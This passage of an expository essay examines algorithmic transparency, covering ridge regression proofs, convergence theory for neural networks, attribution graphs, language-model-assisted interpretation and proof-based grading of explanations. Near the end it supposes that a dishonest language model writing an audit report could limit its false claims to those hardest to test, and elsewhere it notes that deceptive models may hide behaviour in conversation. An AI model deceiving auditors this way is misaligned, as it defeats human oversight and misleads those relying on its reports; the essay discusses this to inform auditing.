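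The verdicts are reversed for decision trees. According to the survey, a tree too large to simulate or decompose can still be algorithmically transparent. The usual training procedure picks the most helpful test at each step and never revisits its choices. On the exclusive-or problem from the previous section, neither input helps by itself, so a procedure that stops when no single test helps will produce a tree with one leaf, which is wrong half the time. A tree of depth 2 would get every case right, so nobody can prove that this procedure always finds the best tree.

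| | Lipton's definition, applied to the usual training | The survey's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a squared penalty | pass | pass |
| Support vector machine | pass | fail |
| Large decision tree | fail | pass |
| Multi-layer neural network | fail, as of 2016 | fail |

### Ridge regression with five coefficients or a million

Ridge regression is a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients. With one feature x and one coefficient w, the loss is

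Σ(y − wx)² + λw²,

where the modeller chooses the strength of the penalty, λ. Take two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 3, and let λ be 3. The loss works out as 8w² − 16w + 13, which equals 8(w − 1)² + 5. Its graph is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 1, and no other value of w does as well.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, finds this point by repeatedly moving w downhill. Each move is the slope, 16(w − 1), multiplied by a constant called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.05, each step cuts the distance to the solution to a fifth. At 0.125, w jumps back and forth between 0 and 2 forever if it starts at 0, and at any higher rate it moves further away each time. The proof that training converges therefore holds only for learning rates below 0.125.

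For any number of coefficients, let X be a table with one row per example and one column per feature, y the list of outcomes and w the list of coefficients. Write |a|² for the sum of the squares of the entries in a list a. The loss is |y − Xw|² + λ|w|², and its lowest point is

w* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. To see that no other solution is as good, change w* by any list of amounts v. The slope at w* is zero, so the loss rises by exactly |Xv|² + λ|v|². The first term is never negative, and the second is positive unless every entry of v is zero.

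This argument that the solution is unique is the same for a million coefficients as for five, and a reader can check it in a few minutes. Solving the million-coefficient equation by hand, using elimination, would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, or roughly 50 billion years at five seconds each. Even one prediction from the finished model would take about 116 days. Lipton's demand therefore limits how long and difficult the algorithm and its proof can be, but not the size of the model.

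The proof depends on the penalty. Suppose the feature appears in the data twice, say as income on a tax return and on the application form, with identical values. Without a penalty, any two coefficients that add up to 1.6 fit the two examples equally well, such as 0.8 and 0.8, or 100 and −98.4. If a later applicant's two figures differ by one unit, coefficients of 100 and −98.4 can shift her prediction by about 100. With λ = 3, the only solution gives both columns a coefficient of 8/13, or about 0.62. Lipton's claim about linear models therefore needs a condition, such as a positive penalty or enough independent data.

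### A tiny network with two answers

A network can be small enough to run in one's head and still lack a unique solution. Consider a network with two parameters, u and v:

y = v × relu(u × x)

The training data have two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with y = 2. The single hidden unit can respond to positive or negative inputs, but not both. v starts at 1, a coin toss sets the starting value of u to 1 or −1, and training uses gradient descent in small steps.

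| | u starts at 1 | u starts at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters after training | u = 1.41, v = 1.41 | u = −1.41, v = 1.41 |
| Output for x = 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Output for x = −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of squared errors | 4 | 4 |

Both results are the best this network can do, but they make opposite predictions, so if the output were a credit limit, the coin toss would determine who got one.

Requiring unique parameters would be too strict, because different parameters can produce the same outputs. In this network, doubling u and halving v leaves every output the same. This is why, as *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) explains, ReLU networks trained without a penalty always have infinitely many optimal solutions. A penalty on the weights may remove this kind of ambiguity. Here it would determine the relative sizes of u and v, but not the sign of u,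 because squaring gives u and −u the same penalty. The tiny network therefore fails even the milder requirement that training always leads to the same predictions.

### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a large network's training recipe is easier to understand than the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They propose that researchers, at least for now, understand networks through their architecture, objective and learning rule, and that neuroscientists likewise focus on how brains develop and learn.

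Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by arguing that most of the information in the weights comes from the world, which may have no short description. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no one could work this out from a general principle. They report that researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. Reading that many at one a minute would take 42 weeks of full-time work, and they stress that even the compressed networks are not understandable in any meaningful sense.

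The claim that a trained network has no compact description is a conjecture, and someone may yet find one. Circuits in sparse transformers show that parts of a network can have short descriptions, but nobody has described a whole network this way.

Meeting Lipton's demand also takes more than being able to read the code. The learning rule for the tiny network fits on one line, and anyone who knows some calculus can follow each update, but they can't tell which of the two results they will get until they know the starting value. To meet the demand, they need a proof about where the updates lead.

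### What the training method leaves out

An auditor may understand training perfectly and still not learn what she wants to know. Suppose she fits ridge regression, with a tiny penalty, to the flu example, where adding age group reverses the sign of the weight on vaccination. The same proof covers the models with and without age group, and it doesn't show that a reader might misinterpret the model that omits age group. Similarly, a proof of convergence would not have revealed that the pneumonia model's result for asthma was misleading.

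Lillicrap and Kording concede that they can't explain a trained network's decisions, and defend their proposal on practical grounds. Someone who knows how a network was trained can adapt the method to train a network for another task, whereas the trained network alone is of little use beyond its original task. This is a good argument for engineers, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why this model rejected her.

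A reader who knows the training objective can infer some properties of the fitted model. In ridge regression, two identical columns always get equal coefficients, because if the coefficients differed, replacing both with their average would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. The reader can know this about a model with a million coefficients without looking at it. But it is true of every ridge model, so she still has to look at the coefficients to find out what this one learned from its data.

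### What theory can now predict

In 2016, Lipton wrote that deep learning's optimisation procedures were powerful, but that people didn't understand how they worked and couldn't guarantee in advance that they would work on new problems. He added that humans don't have algorithmic transparency either. Researchers have since proved some guarantees, usually under conditions that practical training doesn't meet.

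One approach replaces the training procedure. *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) restated the training of certain ReLU networks with a weight penalty as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. Standard software can find a global minimum in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the problem's size.

Other proofs concern methods closer to ordinary training. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, analysed networks whose parameters move in the direction that reduces the loss, with added random noise and a penalty that pulls them towards zero. They proved that the average training loss falls exponentially towards a floor. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and assumes that the parameters change continuously instead of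 in steps.

The loss keeps falling as long as the network can adjust its output for each training example independently of the others. Nearly all random starts allow this if the network is wide enough. Earlier proofs typically kept the parameters close to their starting values so that this stayed true. Tsipory and colleagues instead used an inequality, inspired by the second law of thermodynamics, that limits how likely rare, unfavourable parameter values can become during training. Their argument relies on noise in the training, which also keeps the loss from reaching zero. For networks with one hidden layer, they showed that the loss can still go to zero, with high probability, if one switches the noise off after a while.

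Their guarantee requires very wide networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width has to grow with the square of the number of examples for one hidden layer, and with the cube for deeper networks. For 1,000 examples, that means about a million units in a single hidden layer, or a billion per layer in a deeper network. The network with 500 hidden units would be wide enough for only about 22 examples. The theorem therefore sets a minimum model size, while the argument from working memory sets a maximum.

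*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves a result about ordinary gradient descent for many kinds of network, including transformers. From almost every starting point, training gets close to a stationary point, where the slope of the loss is zero. The theorem assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, the loss is the squared error, and the learning rate is small enough. At least one layer must also be large enough. In Wang's transformer example, it must be wider than the number of examples multiplied by the number of outputs, so a million examples and a thousand outputs would require more than a billion units.

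Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that practical networks have widths far smaller than the size of the dataset. They argue that a theory of training is still emerging, and that it resembles physics in predicting averages and overall trends instead of individual weights.

If a network is extremely wide and its weights start at the usual scale, each weight barely moves during training. With squared error and small steps, the trained network makes the same predictions as a form of ridge regression whose features are fixed at the start. Theorists can calculate how well it will do on new data if they know enough about the structure of the data. Unlike real networks, however, such a network learns no new features in its hidden units. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) proved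 that networks with a different scaling can both learn features and reach the lowest loss, but the proof applies only to infinitely wide networks.

In the one-coefficient model, the curvature of the loss is 16, and training converges only if this is below 2 divided by the learning rate. In a network, the curvature changes during training. When each step uses the whole dataset, the greatest curvature typically rises to about this limit and stays there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops rising, and can predict the path of the parameters in quantitative detail.

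| Regularity that Simon and colleagues describe | Where it holds | What theory still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Networks without clipping learn the strongest patterns in the data first | special starting values and simplified data | a general account of networks with clipping |
| Curvature levels off near 2 divided by the learning rate | training on the whole dataset at each step | a quantitative explanation of the rise in realistic networks |
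| The best learning rate for a small model also suits a large one | wide models with suitably scaled weights | a full explanation of why it works at practical widths |
| Loss falls predictably with more data, computation and parameters | models of the same architectural family | a way to predict the rate of the fall in advance |

These results show that Lipton's verdict is too pessimistic about understanding, but they don't meet his demand. Tsipory and colleagues' theorem is about the loss, and many different networks can have a low loss. Wang doesn't claim that the solution is unique either. According to Simon and colleagues, even changing the scale of the starting weights can lead training to a fundamentally different type of solution.

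The new theory also does not resolve the auditor's objection. Tsipory and colleagues require only that the labels in the training data be bounded, so their guarantee covers a network that has memorised the results of coin tosses. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and want it to be used alongside research on the insides of trained networks.

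### Reading a proof

Working memory and paper matter for algorithmic transparency because someone has to read the proof. In the ridge proof, a reader has to keep track of w*, the change v and two squared terms, all of which she can write down. The proof doesn't depend on the number of coefficients, so it is no harder to follow for a larger model.

Tsipory and colleagues' proof requires much more of the reader. The main text is about an eighth of the document, and the rest is references and appendices containing the proofs. The theorem relates the network's width to the number of examples, the noise level, the scale of the output and how distinct the inputs are. A reader with the proof on paper can look up each of these quantities when she needs it, but she may check every line without understanding why the whole argument works, as with the four-colour proof.

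An auditor can leave a proof like this to mathematicians because it covers every model that meets its conditions, whereas an explanation of individual weights may be out of date as soon as someone retrains the model. If a bank refits a ridge regression every night, the auditor only has to check that the penalty is still positive and that the new coefficients satisfy the equation for w*.

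## Computers and language models as reading aids

The auditor who checks the bank's new coefficients every morning would probably not do this by hand. Paper only stores information for her, but a computer can also calculate, search and draw, and a language model can read a network and describe it in words. These aids remove some limits on model size and introduce others.

### Running and changing the model

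A computer that does 100 billion operations per second can make the prediction in a fiftieth of a second, while a person would take 317 years. The limit of 350 steps no longer applies, but simulatability stops being a useful test, because every model passes when a computer does the steps, whether or not the person understands the model.

Computers also make many what-if questions easy to answer. For the depth-10 tree, a short program can run all 1,024 inputs and list those that end in class 4, which would take a reader hours with the printed table. But running every input soon becomes impossible as models grow. A model with a hundred yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and running them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

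Researchers can use a computer to change the inside of a model as well as its input. The Python package *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, lets them set a language model's internal units to any value and see how the output changes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed internal units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. When they suppressed the units for Texas and activated those for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before its capital, which its ordinary answers alone would not have shown.

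To run this experiment, the researchers first had to know which units stood for Texas. Their version of the model had 30 million units, so they needed a map to find the right ones.

### Drawing a smaller graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how the team at Anthropic draws these maps, which they call attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. They build it in four steps:

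1. They train an extra network to imitate the model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features, of which few are active at once. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active per token.
2. They run the real model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. They also add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the features get wrong, so that the output matches exactly.
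3. They draw an edge between two features if one directly affects the other. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum, in which every earlier feature contributes its activity multiplied by a weight.
4. They remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The third step works for the same reason that the small network reduces to y = 9 + x₁ − 5x₂ once the reader knows which units are active.

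Without the fourth step, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. How much to remove is a choice between a graph that people can read and one that covers more of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

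The score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27, about a ninth as many, lowers the score by a third.

The researchers then group the remaining features by hand. For example, they treat three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts as one, because an acronym uses only the word's first letter. This grouping does the chunking for the reader, and they found no automatic method that did it well enough.

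The finished graph stays on the screen and the reader can go back to any node, so her time, rather than her working memory, limits how large a graph she can understand. According to Anthropic, it takes a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per graph and one graph per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 75 weeks of full-time work.

Many of those hours would be wasted, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed criterion, and they say that even their published successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

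Some of the failures have known causes. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct date. The model does that in its attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. Another prompt disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

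A readable graph can also be wrong, because the imitation may reach the same output as the real model in a different way. The researchers test for this by changing features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graph is accurate enough to suggest hypotheses, but its predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

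### Language models that read and report

If one graph takes hours to understand, a natural next step is to have a language model read it. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that does this. The user types a question in ordinary language, a language model rewrites it, a router picks a suitable analysis tool, and the user gets a chart with an explanation. The user no longer has to know how to program, but still needs a way to tell whether the explanation is right.

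So far, language models' descriptions of network parts are often unreliable. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels for their features, but generally found human labels more reliable. Using a language model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found robust rules for at most 15% of the weights they sampled. They also estimated how much of the variation in scores reflected real differences between weights rather than the choice of text. It was 85–90% in the sparse models but only 47% in the dense model trained on general text. Whether a description of a weight in an ordinary, dense network looks right may therefore depend on the text used to test it.

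These figures depend on the weights as well as on the language model's skill as a reader, since some weights may have no short description. But stronger language models found more rules that passed, so the rates may rise.

People also mislabel features. Working from examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature detected sums ending in 5. It responds more specifically to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could check it against all 10,000 possible sums in two-digit addition, but nobody can list every possible request to check a feature about refusals.

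Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having a language model teach people about itself in conversation, instead of labelling parts. The model would keep track of what the user knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she hadn't thought to ask for. To test whether she has learned anything, an examiner would give her new cases and ask her to predict the model's response. For example, if she has learned from the conversation that the model gives flowery answers higher ratings, she should be able to predict which of two new answers it will rate higher.

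This test is close to simulatability, but she doesn't have to carry out any steps, so it doesn't limit the model's size. As with the guessing tasks in the apartment study, though, she might predict well from a rule of thumb that has little to do with how the model works, and fail on the first unusual case.

A bigger problem is that the model doing the teaching may be mistaken or dishonest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour, and that conversation may not reveal important behaviour in a deceptive model. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend inspecting the model's internals. They also suggest questioning the model while changing its internal units, which would make a false story harder to keep up.

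*Interpreting Agentic Systems* raises the further difficulty that what a user learns depends on the questions she asks. Two auditors could talk to the same model and come away with different accounts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people could share and correct. This would help the auditors check whether they understood the model's explanation the same way, but not whether the explanation was true, because the same model wrote both the explanation and the summary.

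### Scoring an explanation by its proof

Readers can test an explanation without trusting its author by checking whether it helps to prove something. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer had to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and on average they were correct 99.9% of the time.

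In the researchers' short explanation, the transformer attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one less, so the largest usually gets most of the attention.

A computer can prove how accurate a transformer is, without using the explanation, by running all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. Knowing how the parts fit together makes the proof shorter. For instance, the computer only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because if the transformer gets all the related inputs of this kind right, it must also get an input with four different numbers right. Shorter proofs treat groups of inputs together and assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

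| Proof | Operations | Time by hand at five seconds each | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 22 million years | 99.9% |
| Use the way the parts fit together | 34 million | 5 years | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 4 months | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for parts that barely vary | 2 million | 4 months | 34.9% |

The operation counts are rough, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 transformers. The last two rows show how proofs can be used to grade explanations. Both proofs take about the same amount of computation, but the one that uses more knowledge of the transformer guarantees twice the accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as assessing an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

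An auditor wouldn't have to do the 34 million operations herself. The proof consists of a general argument that a certain program never overstates a transformer's accuracy, and a record of running that program on this transformer. She would read the argument and leave the run to a computer. As with ridge regression, the part people read needn't grow with the number of parameters.

The main obstacle is noise. Small errors in different parts of a network tend to cancel out, but anyone writing a proof has to assume they add up unless they can show why they don't. If ten successive steps could each inflate a value by 10%, the worst case is 2.6 times the true value, even if the real error is tiny. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation. In that case, no short proof could guarantee much about a deep network, even if people understood its main mechanism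 perfectly.

Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have proved useful bounds for transformers that do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. They wrote those proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to applying the method to larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the search for circuits and proves that they hold over ranges of inputs, but it relies on verification software that can't yet handle the most advanced models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove that an attention mechanism found on one input also works on similar ones. Its guarantees become looser as the model gets wider, and are already fairly loose for GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

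A guarantee also needs a precise definition of the right answer, such as "the largest of four numbers" rather than "a fair loan decision."

### Whose understanding it is

If a computer runs the proof and a language model writes the summary, it is unclear how much the auditor herself understands. According to the extended mind argument in philosophy, a notebook can be part of its owner's memory if she relies on it the way other people rely on recall. On this view, the doctor with the printed CHADS₂ sheet might count as remembering the score just as well as his colleague who learned it by heart.

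Anyone who accepts this has to give up the argument that models must be small because working memory is limited, or at least the version that requires a person to have the whole model in memory. A printed tree with 1,023 tests would be in the memory of anyone who keeps it to hand, and the seven billion parameters on a researcher's hard disk might be in the researcher's memory too. But owning the disk doesn't help the researcher explain a single output, so even if this view of memory is right, it doesn't settle what counts as understanding.

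An auditor has weaker grounds for relying on a language model's report than a notebook's owner has for relying on her notebook. The owner usually wrote the entries herself and once had reason to believe them, whereas the auditor never saw the evidence behind the report. If she accepts from the report that a loan model does not use applicants' postcodes, she is relying on a summary that she may be unable to check.

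People often rely on such summaries. Few doctors have checked the data behind CHADS₂, but other researchers can, and doctors can find out whether they have. The auditor's position is similar if the report makes testable claims. A computer can test "Changing the postcode never changes the decision" by trying it on thousands of applications and looking for a counterexample, but "The model considers the applicant's circumstances" is too vague to test. The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim collected are also testable, because they are pieces of code.

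### Whether a large network can be compressed

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that an accurate report could ever be short enough to fit in a person's short-term memory. Such a report would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, while an advanced model's weights take up terabytes. The report would have to compress the weights by at least a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. They add that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where the risks often lie.

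The paragraph limit applies the argument from working memory to the explanation instead of the model, and it fails for the same reason, since an explanation can also be written down. A 300-page book holds about 600 kilobytes, several hundred times as much as the paragraph. But a terabyte is more than a million times larger than the book, so writing the explanation down still doesn't give us reason to hope for a complete one.

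A better reply is that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about smaller models applies only to descriptions that could replace the model. For example, "return the largest number" would make Gross and colleagues' transformers unnecessary. But "raising x₂ never raises the output" answers a question about the small network's behavior on every input without helping anyone rebuild the network. A short statement can answer an auditor's question even if the whole model has no short description.

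Questions about edge cases are harder to answer. A proof can put an upper bound on the number of edge cases without listing them, but the bound may be too loose to be reassuring. The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 17 million inputs, although the transformers got about 13,000 wrong. It also doesn't identify the wrong answers, one of which could matter more than all the others.

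Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components that a model with 70 billion parameters used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is a fair warning that a circuit description may not generalise far. But their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" seems too harsh, since Lindsey and colleagues used their graph to predict correctly that replacing Texas with California would change the answer.

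They would prefer to study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. This could work well where the details average out, as in Herbert Simon's example of a building where one thermometer per room is enough. The reader would still have a simplified account of the model and would have to find out where it fails.

### The limits that remain

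With these aids, the size budget applies to the report, not the model. At 200 words a minute, an auditor could read about 96,000 words in an eight-hour day, though she would take much longer if she had to combine claims from different pages. A shorter report takes less time to read but leaves more out, as the smaller attribution graphs did.

She also has to allow time for checking. Suppose a report makes 200 claims, ten of which are wrong, and she tests 20 at random. She has about a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only one claim is wrong, her chance falls to 10%, and she would have to test all 200 to be sure of finding it.

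Some claims take more work to test than others. She can check what the model does with one application by running it once. A claim about every possible application needs either a proof or a search through all of them, and a search that finds no counterexample in a million tries may still have missed one. If a dishonest language model wrote the report, it could limit its false claims to the ones that are hardest to test, and checking a random sample of the easy ones would find nothing wrong.
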